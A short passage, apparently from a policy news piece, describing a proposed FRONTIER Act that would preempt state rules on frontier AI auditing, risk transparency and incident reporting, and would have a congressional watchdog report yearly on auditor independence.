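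The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for auditing, catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting. The summary lists Illinois's law among those this provision targets. States could then no longer try stricter rules, such as assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Congress's own watchdog would report to it each year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry, and if they weren't, Congress would have to change the law itself.
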